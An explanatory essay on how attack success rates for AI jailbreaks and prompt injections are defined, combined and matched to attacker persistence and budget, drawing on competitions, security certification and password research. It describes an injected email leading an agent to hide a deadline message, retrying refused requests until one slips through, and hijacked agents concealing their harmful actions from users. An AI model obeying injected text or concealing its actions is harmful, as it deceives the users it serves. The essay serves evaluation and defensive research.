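# Matching safety metrics to assumptions about an attacker's persistence and budget

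## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate, or ASR, is a percentage that shows how often attackers get an AI system to do something its makers forbid. Testers play the attackers, a practice called red teaming. They try to break the system, then divide the number of successes by a total. Developers quote the result as evidence that a model is safe, or at least safer than the last one, and researchers use it to rank methods of attack. The result depends heavily on the total, and testers differ in both what they divide by and how they count successes.

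Most of these attacks are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who finds a way to get the model to do something it should refuse. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to get round the restrictions on a model's output. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in something the model will read. NIST calls this *indirect* prompt injection, since a user can also inject instructions directly. The target is usually an agent, meaning a language model that can also take actions such as reading mail, running code and filling in forms. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox contains instructions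 to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

Either way, the attacker's goal is one forbidden outcome, such as one hijacked action or an answer to one harmful request. An attempt is one input that the attacker sends in pursuit of the goal, plus the one response to it. A judge then labels each response a success or failure for the attacker. The judge can be a person, a rule (such as checking whether the response contains a refusal phrase) or another language model.

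### Attempts or goals

Dziemian and colleagues collected their data in a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 different models. The most resistant model was Claude Opus 4.5 and the least resistant was Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of roughly 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts against Gemini. The competition had 37 scenarios, each with its own goal, and attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of them (35.1%) against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini. Gemini was therefore seventeen times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 when measured by attempts, but a little under three times as vulnerable when measured by scenarios.

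An earlier competition, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), produced an even wider gap. Participants succeeded in about 62,000 of roughly 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4%, but every model failed at least once on every behaviour they targeted. The paper uses "ASR" for both kinds of figure.

A thousand clumsy attempts lower the share of attempts that succeed without making the system safer. The share of goals achieved never falls as attempts accumulate, because a later failure doesn't undo an earlier success. Both measures are legitimate, but readers can't tell which one "0.5%" refers to without the denominator.

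An attack success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, participants could try an attack, look at the response and then decide whether to submit it for judging. The 8,648 successes left after the organisers removed duplicates were 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The organisers divide by attempts, which seems right because that includes failures that participants chose not to submit.

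A single attack success rate can combine results in up to three steps. The tester first combines the attempts at each goal, either by averaging them or by counting the goal as achieved if any attempt succeeded, or only if all of them did. The tester then combines the goals, usually with a plain average, and finally the attack methods, if there was more than one. Suppose one method succeeds on four goals out of ten and a second succeeds on three others. The better method scores 40%, but an attacker who can use both scores 70%, even though the responses and labels are the same.

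The notation for success over multiple attempts is ambiguous. ASR@k usually means the share of goals on which at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it cannot fall as k grows. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) uses ASR(k) for nearly the opposite measure, which counts a jailbreak prompt only if the judge returns a harmful verdict in all k evaluations. Its reported figures dropped by 12 to 24 percentage points as k went from 1 to 10. This measure was meant to distinguish reliable successes from flukes, but a reader who confuses it with ASR@k will mistake a stricter test for a weaker attacker.

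### Pass@k and its move to safety

The at-least-one rule came from research on software that writes software. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) built a system that turned line-by-line pseudocode into C++. They measured its "success rate at B", the share of test examples for which it found an acceptable program within B trials, where a trial was one compilation and one run against test cases. The system succeeded on 25.6% of the examples with only its top translation and on 44.7% with 100 trials. B was a budget, but it did not represent any particular person's resources. Kulal and colleagues counted trials to keep comparisons fair across different computing environments.

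Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, used the measure under the name pass@k and credited it to Kulal and colleagues. The model writes k samples for each problem, and the problem counts as solved if any sample passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks on what the program does. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. (The paper also gives an unbiased way of estimating pass@k from a larger pool of samples.)

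Chen and colleagues also interpret pass@k in a way that matters for safety. Pass@k is the score that would result if an oracle who knew the tests picked the best of the k samples. For a further-trained version of Codex, one sample solved 37.7% of the problems, and the oracle's pick out of 100 solved 77.5%. Picking by the model's own confidence, without the tests, solved only 44.5%, so most of the benefit of 100 samples depended on being able to recognise a right answer.

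Safety researchers adopted pass@k with almost no change in wording. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives both definitions. In pass@k, at least one of k attempts must solve the problem, and in ASR@k, at least one must jailbreak the model on the prompt. The mathematics is the same, but a high ASR@k is bad. People therefore have a motive to quote a large k when promoting a coding model and a small k when defending a chatbot.

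It is also harder to confirm that a jailbreak succeeded than that code works. Unit tests do make errors. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites earlier work on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, in which agents could pass without fixing the issue on 5.3% of the tasks in one version and 7.7% in another. But a jailbreak judge has to decide whether a piece of prose gives harmful help, and errors there can be much more common. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found that three AI judges caught between 6% and 65% of the responses that people had marked as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that a judge that scores well on ordinary text can become unreliable on the output of a model under attack.

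Attackers also differ in whether they have an oracle, a way to tell if an attempt succeeded. An attacker who hijacks a payment knows whether the money arrived, but one who asks for technical instructions may be unable to tell a working answer from confident nonsense. ASR@100 probably overstates the danger from the second attacker, because it counts any success the judge could find, even one the attacker wouldn't recognize.

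For a single goal the effect of retrying is easy to compute. Let p be the per-attempt rate, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let the attempts be independent. All k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt has a probability p = 1% of succeeding. A run of 90 attempts against the same unchanged system then contains at least one success about 60% of the time.

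Real attacks need not behave like this, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge. Attackers learn from refusals, much as the search devised by Kulal and colleagues learned from compiler errors, so their attempts are not independent. Goals also differ in difficulty, so an average over goals cannot simply be used as p. The 2026 competition illustrates how far off the formula can be. Participants made roughly 12,000 attempts on 37 scenarios, or about 320 per scenario. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had carried an independent 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke 35.1%. Presumably a few easy scenarios accounted for most of the successes, though participants also spread their effort unevenly.

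### What the number estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate and ask what it estimates. They compare it to a result from a clinical trial. If 40% of the patients in a trial were alive after three years, that is a fact about those patients, and doctors care about it because they want to know how other patients will fare. Nobody would compare a three-year survival rate for one treatment with a two-year rate for another. They argue that people often make this kind of comparison in red teaming, and they cite a published example in which one side's ASR allowed 392 responses per goal and the other's allowed one.

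Four things determine what an ASR measures: the criteria for success, the distribution of goals, the conditions on the attacker, and the aggregation rule. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first three a probabilistic threat model. The hijacking competition is a convenient example of all four.

An attack there usually counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message hid the fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action about 16% of the time and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives a success rate of 8.5%. Counting the action alone would nearly double the rate for the same model and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues define the success criteria as the verdicts of an ideal referee, which the judge that a tester actually uses can only approximate, often poorly.

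The distribution of goals is the population that the tested goals are supposed to represent. Dziemian and colleagues worked with AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute to design scenarios that resemble real uses of agents. That is sensible, but success in 35.1% of those 37 scenarios does not mean that attacks would achieve 35.1% of the goals criminals have for an email assistant.

Conditions cover the attacker's access, knowledge and resources. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their injection, and they knew the exact action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have either advantage. But each attack got a single turn, so participants could not follow up on the agent's reply.

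For a goal picked at random from the distribution, the attack success rate with one attempt is the probability that the response meets the success criteria. With k attempts, it is the probability that at least one of the k responses does. More data will make each estimate more precise but will not make the two converge, just as a larger trial would not turn two-year survival into three-year survival.

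It is safer for testers to also state whether an ASR is a share of goals or of attempts, because usage varies. Chouldechova and colleagues hold that it is a share of goals and that the word "attack" in the name is misleading. But their own introduction defines ASR as the fraction of attacks judged successful, and both competitions use the share of attempts as their main figure.

If different values of k define different quantities, choosing k means making an assumption about the attacker. ASR@1 describes someone who gives up after one refusal, as many people do. ASR@100 describes someone with the time, or a script, to try 100 times. No value in between describes attackers in general. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) call for testers to specify multi-attempt threat models in advance. Otherwise, testers could see how the rate climbs with k and then choose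 the k that gives the rate they want.

The k in a published figure also has to match the number of attempts actually made. The 35.1% for Opus 4.5 came from a crowd that made about 320 attempts per scenario, in a competition where most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, so it is a poor estimate of one person's chances. For the benchmark built from the earlier competition, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that a single query broke 20% to 60% of behaviours, depending on the model, and that most models were close to 100% by ten queries. But the organisers had picked those queries from attacks that had already worked, so a k of 10 leaves out the 1.8 million attempts that went into finding them.

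## Describing the attacker before choosing a number

Every choice of k assumes a particular attacker, so it makes sense to describe the attacker before choosing k. Security engineers call this description a threat model. It covers who is attacking, what they want, what access they have and what they can spend. To choose k, the evaluator has to turn the threat model into an attacker profile, which expresses the same description in numbers: attempts, money, time, skill, accounts and goals sought.

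People who evaluate ciphers, smartcards and passwords faced this problem long before chatbots existed. Much of what they worked out also applies to AI, usually with some adjustment.

### The work factor

A system's work factor is the effort an attacker must spend to break it. Ciphers are the clearest example. If a key has n bits, an attacker who tries keys one by one needs about 2^(n−1) trials on average, so each extra bit doubles the work. The designer only has to claim that breaking the cipher would take more work than any plausible attacker could do, not that it is unbreakable.

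Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that safety tests of language models lack a comparable measure. They imagine asking two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once and the other only on the tenth attempt. With a budget of ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

They propose raising the budget in steps, recording the share of harmful requests that have succeeded at each step, and reporting the average number of computing operations used when that share first reaches 50%. Counting operations lets them compare attacks that use little computation with those that use a lot. If the share never reaches 50%, they record the number as infinite, which means only that the attack fell short within their largest budget of ten queries to the model.

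A work factor also depends on the attack as much as on the system. On one small model from 2024, the most demanding of the three attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested needed about 17 times as much computation as the least demanding to reach 50%. An attacker who knows all three will presumably use the least demanding, so its work factor is the one that matters to the defender. An undiscovered attack may need even less computation. No one can list the inputs that would make a language model misbehave, whereas a cipher's designer can count the possible keys. For AI systems, a measured work factor is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and it can fall as soon as someone publishes a better attack.

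### Points for time, skill and access

An attacker short of one form of effort can often make up for it with another. The Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for certifying the security of computer products, accounts for this by having the evaluator score what an attack requires on five factors. The sum of these scores is the attack potential that an attacker needs.

| Factor | Points |
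|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 7 for two months, rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the target | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical |
| Window of opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 for easy, 4 for moderate, 10 for difficult |
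| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several kinds of bespoke |

A total of 0 to 9 points counts as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High. A product certified against High attackers must withstand every attack that scores 24 or less, so it fails if even one attack worth 21 points works.

Attacking a public chatbot requires only public information and a laptop, and access is unlimited if nobody is watching, so only time and expertise add points to the score. A jailbreak that takes an expert a week scores 7, which is Basic. One that takes an expert two months scores 13, which is still only Enhanced-Basic.

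Monitoring affects the score through the window of opportunity, which depends on the risk of detection, how long the attacker needs access, and how many samples of the product the attack uses up. For a smartcard, a sample is a card that the attacker may destroy. The nearest equivalent for a hosted AI model is probably an account, which the provider can ban. If the two-month jailbreak uses up a hundred accounts, the window becomes "difficult" and the score rises from 13 to 23, which is High, even though the model is no better at refusing than before.

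The smartcard version of the method also suits AI in how it separates two kinds of work. O'Donoghue (2026) explains in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* that it scores finding an attack separately from using it, while the general version combines the two. The difference is large for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a system's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. Finding one might take experts months, but someone who copies it from a website needs a few minutes and no expertise, and would score zero. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the profile describes the person who finds the jailbreak or the people who copy it.

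The points are rough. According to the Common Criteria manual, its values are "not mathematically proven" and evaluators may need to adjust them. O'Donoghue, who chairs a group on attacks at GlobalPlatform, an industry body for secure devices, complains that evaluators now use the smartcard method for purposes its designers never intended. The method gives a lot of weight to physical attacks and hardly considers attacks that combine several weaknesses. His example is an attack on the protected part of a phone's processor that chained four weaknesses. Finding each one was worth only 6 to 8 points, but together they gave the attacker control. He lists agentic AI as a "new topic" affecting how long it takes to find a weakness, but proposes no points for it.

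The labels also mean different things in different versions. In the general version, a product resists Moderate attackers if the easiest way to break it scores 20 points. In the smartcard version, which also assigns points differently, a score of 20 means the product resists only Basic attackers. So "withstands a moderate attacker" is about as ambiguous as an attack success rate reported on its own.

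The main problem with using the score to choose k is that it doesn't count attempts. A week adds one point whether the attacker is a person who types 50 attempts a day, for a total of 350, or a script that sends one per second, for a total of about 600,000.

### Passwords and the two ways to read a curve

Password research is the closest parallel to ASR@k because it counts attempts. Its basic distinction is between online and offline guessing. An online attacker enters guesses on a login page, where the site can slow them down or lock the account. An offline attacker has stolen a file of scrambled passwords and checks guesses against it on their own hardware, where the site can't interfere.

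In *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research* (2014), Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot found an enormous gap between the number of guesses a password must survive online, at a login page, and offline, against a stolen password file. The security blog Ride the Lightning gives round figures of about a million guesses online and about 100 trillion offline. In a later article, *Pushing on String*, Florêncio and colleagues describe a "don't care" region in between. A password in that region is already strong enough to survive online guessing but still too weak to survive offline guessing, so making it somewhat stronger achieves nothing.

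A hosted model resembles the login page, since the provider sees every attempt and can cut the attacker off. A model whose weights anyone can download resembles the stolen file. An attacker can also combine the two, which has no close parallel with passwords. The attacker develops an input on a downloaded model and then sends only the finished version to the hosted one, which Chouldechova and colleagues call a transfer attack. The provider would see one attempt, so a count of attempts on the hosted model would leave out nearly all the work.

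AI safety presumably has "don't care" regions too. Suppose a new defence raises the number of attempts a jailbreak typically needs from 1,000 to 10,000. This would barely affect people who give up after five attempts, or a script that can send a million. The improvement helps only if real attackers have budgets between these extremes. But planning for the strongest attacker by default would be a mistake. Florêncio and colleagues also found that offline attacks, the usual justification for demanding complicated passwords, are possible in far fewer circumstances than people generally believe.

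In *The science of guessing* (2012), Bonneau supplied the mathematics for attackers who give up. He analysed the passwords of almost 70 million Yahoo users, with the passwords themselves concealed. He rejected the average number of guesses needed to find a password as a measure, because it describes an attacker who never abandons any account, however hopeless, and all real attackers eventually give up. In a leaked set of 32 million passwords from another site, a little over twenty users seemed to have random 128-bit strings, and those accounts alone pushed the average above 2^106 guesses.

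Bonneau's alternatives stop partway. Let p₁ be the share of accounts that use the most common password, p₂ the share that use the next most common, and so on. An attacker who makes β guesses at each account, in the best possible order, breaks a share

λ_β = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_β

which Bonneau calls the β-success-rate. The α-work-factor, μ_α, turns the question round. It is the smallest number of guesses per account that breaks at least a share α of accounts:

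μ_α = the smallest j for which p₁ + p₂ + … + p_j ≥ α

With goals in place of accounts and attempts in place of guesses, λ_β becomes ASR@k, and the α-work-factor becomes the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate. (The 50% threshold that Ehghaghi and colleagues use is of this second kind, with computation in place of attempts.) Both come from one curve of success against attempts. If the evaluator knows the attacker's budget, perhaps because the service limits attempts, the success rate at that budget is the useful figure. If the budget is unknown but the developer considers a certain success rate unacceptable, the number of attempts needed to reach that rate is more useful.

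An attacker who breaks an account early can skip the remaining guesses, so Bonneau added a third measure, α-guesswork, which is the average number of guesses actually made per account.

An invented test with ten goals shows how the three measures differ. The attacker achieves four goals on the first attempt, two on the tenth and one on the hundredth, and never achieves the other three. ASR@1 is therefore 40%, ASR@10 is 60% and ASR@100 is 70%. An attacker who wants half the goals must be ready to make 10 attempts at each, and one who wants 70% must be ready to make 100. If the attacker stops working on a goal once it is achieved, a limit of 10 attempts per goal leads to 64 attempts in total, or 6.4 per goal, and a limit of 100 leads to 424. Raising the limit takes 360 more attempts and gains only one more goal, so many attackers would settle for six.

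The security of the Yahoo passwords depended heavily on the attacker. Bonneau estimated that they offered less than 10 bits of security against online guessing across many accounts and about 20 bits against the best offline attack. A secret picked at random from about a thousand possibilities has 10 bits of security, and one picked from about a million has 20.

The comparison between password guessing and AI testing is imperfect. Bonneau assumed a best-case attacker who knows exactly how common each password is, but no one has a ranked list of the inputs most likely to defeat a model. An ASR@k measured with any one method is therefore a lower bound on the best attacker's success rate with k attempts, provided the judge is accurate. Also, a model that has refused a request may comply when the attacker sends the identical text again, whereas a wrong password stays wrong.

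### When another attempt pays

None of this explains where an attacker's budget comes from. Ehghaghi and colleagues assume that real attackers look for a return on investment, and that a defender can succeed by making attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. The simplest version of that idea needs three quantities. Let V be the value of a success to the attacker, c the cost of one attempt and p the chance that it works. An attempt gains pV on average and costs c, so it pays while

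pV > c

If every attempt costs c and has the same probability p of succeeding, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success, at an expected cost of c/p. At ten cents per attempt and a 1% chance of success, the expected cost is $10, so attacks on goals worth less than that lose money on average.

The cost c includes more than the provider's fee. If someone values their time at $30 an hour and spends two minutes writing each attempt and reading the response, each attempt costs them $1, and a success at p = 1% costs $100 on average. A script might cost a cent per attempt, or $1 per success at the same p. A fair estimate of c would also include the risk of losing the account and any effort spent checking whether the answer is genuine.

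The rule doesn't produce a value of k. If p is known and constant, a failure doesn't change the expected value of the next attempt, so an attacker for whom the first attempt was worthwhile should continue until they succeed or run out of money. One reason people give up is that they don't know p. Suppose an attacker thinks two possibilities are equally likely: either each attempt has a 1% chance of success, or the goal is impossible. Success is worth $100 and each attempt costs ten cents. Each failure makes the attacker more confident that the goal is impossible, and after about 220 failures another attempt is no longer worth the money. If success were worth $1,000, the attacker would stop after about 460.

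In this example, a prize ten times as large only about doubles the attacker's persistence, and making attempts ten times cheaper has exactly the same effect. An attacker with a fixed budget could instead make ten times as many attempts at the lower price. An evaluator who expects costs to fall therefore needs to know which attacker is more realistic.

The rule also fails when V isn't money. People attack AI systems out of curiosity or spite, for status, or for a cause. The Common Criteria manual separates three things that "motivation" can mean: how likely an attack is, how much the asset is worth, and how much skill and money the attacker is willing to commit. It concludes that likelihood is hard to infer from motivation except at the extremes, and that value is subjective. Its point system avoids the problem by measuring what an attack requires, not the attacker's reasons. That seems the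 right approach for AI evaluators too, because a hobbyist who spends three weekends on a jailbreak for fun has the same budget as someone who does it for a fee.

### Repeating and learning

So far we have treated persistence as a quantity, but there are two quite different kinds of persistent attacker. A repeater makes the same sort of attempt over and over and hopes one succeeds, while a learner changes the next attempt based on what happened to the last one.

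For either, let p₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, p₂ the chance that the second does if the first has failed, and so on. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_k)

If every attempt has the same chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This formula describes an attacker who repeats the same attack with a known success rate per attempt. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the chance of success rises with each one, sometimes abruptly.

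A learner might make 20 attempts with a 0.1% chance of success each, then discover an approach that works half the time. By attempt 25, the learner's chance of having succeeded at least once is about 97%. A repeater whose chance stays at 0.1% per attempt has only a 2.5% chance by then, and would need about 3,500 attempts to match the learner. No fixed number of repeated attempts is equivalent to learning, because the two attackers were level after 20 attempts, and by attempt 30 the repeater would need nearly 7,000 to match the learner. If the defence stops the repeater's kind of attempt every time, no number is large enough. Raising k in a test that sends unadapted attempts therefore cannot make up for the missing adaptation.

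Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose work Ehghaghi and colleagues summarise, attacked a dozen defences that had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests. They adapted their attacks to each defence, and the attacks succeeded most of the time.

Password research similarly shows that a budget of 100 guesses means very little unless we know what the guesser knows. Bonneau describes a team that cracked a set of leaked passwords about a hundred times as efficiently as an earlier study had, just by using a better word list. Knowledge of the victim helps even more. According to Ride the Lightning, a guessing program given a person's password for another site can succeed within 100 guesses against up to 73% of ordinary users and against 32% of security-conscious ones.

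If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the profile must cover what they know as well as how many attempts they can make. The evaluator should state whether the attacker sees the system's full response or only a refusal, whether they know which defences are in place, and whether they can practise on a copy. The test also needs an attacker who adapts, either skilled people or software that revises its attempts. Hours of expert work may describe the effort better than the number of attempts.

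### Five profiles

The best recent evidence on what attackers spend is about automated attacks. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combine software written for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Officials at the agency said the change was in how quickly, persistently and cheaply people could attack. The weaknesses were all familiar. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agency believes the tools gave typical attackers no new capability.

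Those attackers were mostly using AI to break into other computer systems, not attacking AI models, but one detail is relevant to jailbreaks. Johnson quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, who told a hacker conference that the safeguards of older open models are easy to overcome. He said that, at worst, an attacker can "just start a new session and try, try again", and that this worked well enough for many groups. He also described an agent with very simple instructions that found and exploited a weakness at an Argentine healthcare organisation in 90 minutes. These reports support a profile of an attacker who has low costs, works quickly and keeps retrying, but they don't include the number of attempts.

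Participants in the agent-hijacking competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran made about 585 attempts each on average, which gives one usable figure for a motivated individual. But they spread those attempts over many scenarios and models, and a few enthusiasts may have made a large share of them, so the average doesn't show how long anyone persisted with a single goal.

In the table below, E marks an entry supported by some evidence and A marks an assumption. The assumed figures are starting points for an evaluator to replace.

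| Profile | Attempts per goal | Money | Time | Accounts | Goals sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | 1 or 2 (A) | Nothing beyond a subscription (A) | Minutes (A) | 1 (A) | 1 (A) |
| Curious repeater | 5 to 20 (A) | Nothing beyond a subscription (A) | An evening (A) | 1 (A) | A few (A) |
| Motivated individual | 50 to 500 (A); about 585 over all goals (E) | Up to $500 (A) | Days or weeks (A) | 1 to 5 (A) | Several (A) |
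| Automated script or agent | Repeated retries (E); 1,000 or more (A) | Low (E); $10 to $1,000 (A) | 90 minutes in one case (E); up to several days (A) | Resold access (E); dozens of accounts (A) | Many, in quick succession (E) |
| Funded expert team | Thousands, with adaptation (A) | Hundreds of thousands of dollars (A) | Months (A) | 100 or more (A) | One universal jailbreak or a few valuable goals (A) |

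The entries for the expert team are based on product certification. O'Donoghue's slides put standard equipment at under €10,000 and bespoke equipment at over €200,000, and the Common Criteria scale for time runs past six months. These figures come from hardware attacks, so they indicate what evaluators in that field consider a serious attacker, not what anyone has spent on a jailbreak.

The attempts-per-goal column can be misleading for the automated attacker. Someone who plants the same malicious instruction in emails to 10,000 people makes only one attempt at each person's assistant, but at a 0.5% success rate they would still hijack about 50 assistants. Bonneau makes the same point about passwords, where having many accounts to attack is itself a resource because the attacker can skip the difficult ones. For this kind of attack, the per-attempt rate matters more than ASR@1,000, however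 persistent the attacker is.

A larger number of attempts also does not necessarily mean a more dangerous person. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic found that the highest-risk users stood out by the techniques they asked the model for, and it expects the software they build around the model to soon distinguish them better. The sample contains only people Anthropic caught, who may well be less careful than other attackers.

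The entries for the casual user and the curious repeater are the least certain, though these two groups probably make up most of the people who ever ask a chatbot for something forbidden. AI providers could resolve much of this uncertainty by using their own logs to count how often users try again after a refusal, and how many times they try before giving up.

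## Choosing how to combine attempts, goals and attack methods

Evaluators can choose among several sensible rules for combining attempts, and several others for combining goals and attack methods. A rule that suits one attacker can give badly misleading results for another.

### Combining attempts

Two hypothetical models are tested on the same ten goals. Attempts against Model A succeed 10% of the time on every goal, while attempts against Model B always succeed on one goal and never on the other nine. Averaged over all attempts, both models have a 10% attack success rate.

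Suppose an attacker wants one of the ten goals, picked at random, and can make ten attempts. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, against Model A. It is still 10% against Model B, because retrying never changes the outcome. If a second attacker needs a method that works three times out of three, the chance of success is 0.1% against Model A and 10% against Model B. Model B is therefore much safer than Model A against the first attacker, but much less safe against the second.

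The same comparison works for any pair of models. Let p be the per-attempt rate for one goal, let E stand for the average over goals, and let attempts be independent. Then:

average per-attempt rate = E[p]

ASR@k = E[1 − (1 − p)^k]

all-of-k rate = E[p^k]

If two models have the same average p, the one whose p varies more across goals tends to have a lower ASR@k and a higher all-of-k rate. As k grows, ASR@k approaches the share of goals on which the attack can succeed, which is 100% for Model A and 10% for Model B. The all-of-k rate approaches the share of goals on which the attack never fails, which is zero for Model A and 10% for Model B.

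The average per-attempt rate is the right figure for a large number of people who each ask once. Multiplied by traffic, it gives the expected number of incidents. If users send two million forbidden requests a month and 0.1% succeed, the provider should expect about 2,000 incidents, even if the attempts aren't independent. This estimate requires the tested goals to be as common in the test as they are in real traffic. Model B's 10% rate applies only if one request in ten is for its weak goal. If more people learn about the weakness and half of all requests are for that goal, the rate becomes 50%, with no change to the model. The average also doesn't show what one persistent person could do.

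ASR@k is the right metric for that person, provided one success is enough. Chouldechova and colleagues found a case in which it rose while the average success rate barely changed. They sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models from 2023 under 49 sampling settings, and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The average success rate stayed at around 20% except under the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses climbed as the settings became more random. Randomness made success less likely on many requests, but it raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which can be enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

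Nguyen and colleagues got a starker result with one of the same models, which resisted all 50 of their harmful requests when they asked once. When they sent each request 100 times unchanged, an AI judge found at least one successful attempt for half of the requests.

The judge matters more under this rule than under the average, because every extra response is another chance for it to make a mistake. A cruder judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, while an informal reading by hand found successes on about 42% of them. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses, a batch of 100 harmless responses will contain at least one false success about 87% of the time. An evaluator who uses ASR@k with a large k should therefore check at least a sample of the successes by hand, and preferably all of them.

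The median number of attempts to the first success measures effort, and is the same as Bonneau's α-work-factor for half the goals. For Model A it is 7. For Model B, attacks on most goals never succeed, so the evaluator can only report that the median exceeds the largest number of attempts made. Leaving out those goals would give Model B a median of 1 and make it look like the weaker model. The median also doesn't show how quickly attacks on the easiest goals succeed, though an attacker may choose those goals.

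### The all-of-k rate and pass^k

The all-of-k rate comes from research on whether agents can do ordinary work reliably. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced it as pass^k. It is the chance that all k trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. With 8 successes in 10 trials and k = 3, this is 56/120, or 47%.

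*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 61% of τ-bench retail tasks in a single trial but only 25% in all eight trials. (The paper labels the lower figure "pass@8", which usually means success in at least one of eight trials.) If the agent had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have passed all eight trials only about 2% of the time. So it must have been close to perfect on some tasks and much worse on others, which makes it more like Model B than Model A.

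Newer models still show large gaps between occasional and consistent success. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, completed 89% of the tasks at least once, 52% on an average trial and 11% in all 20 trials. Claude Opus 5 completed 66.5% on an average trial and 47.5% in all 20. Its lead over Qwen was 15 percentage points on an average trial and 37 when every trial had to succeed.

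Success is desirable in these benchmarks, but a successful attack is not, so the all-of-k rule must be applied carefully to safety. If a refusal counts as the success, the share of goals on which the model refuses all k times is exactly 1 − ASR@k. A developer who wants to claim that a model refuses as reliably as it performs tasks should therefore quote ASR@k. The all-of-k rate for attacks counts a goal only if the model complies all k times. This is lenient towards the model, so a low rate is no evidence that it refuses reliably.

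A metric that requires all k attempts to succeed suits attackers who need a dependable tool. Someone who sells a jailbreak has to worry about customers for whom it fails. An unattended script may need a dozen forbidden responses in a row, and if each has an independent 90% chance, the whole job succeeds only 28% of the time. The evaluator should set k to the number of consecutive successes the attacker's plan requires.

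A run of successes also has to consist of separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring error in which the unit tests of a single program are counted as independent attempts. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although neither works. A safety tester would make the same mistake by counting the separate items on a judge's marking sheet as attempts. Jiang and colleagues call their corrected measure "reliability@k", but it still requires only one success in k attempts, so it isn't the all-of-k rate either.

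### Do published rates exaggerate?

*The Great Pretender*, by Monteuuis and colleagues, argues that published attack success rates (ASRs) are systematically inflated, because a jailbreak that works once often fails when the attacker repeats it. It describes a prompt that worked in 5 of 10 attempts, produced by an attack with a reported ASR of 80%. The two figures are compatible, because an attack can break 80% of goals with prompts that each work half the time.

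The drop of 12 to 24 percentage points mentioned earlier comes from their main experiment, which covered four attacks, five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and two judge models. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten, instead of one, lowered the success rate in all 11 combinations they tested but didn't change the ranking of the attacks. The rate for an attack called PAIR fell from 96% to 80%.

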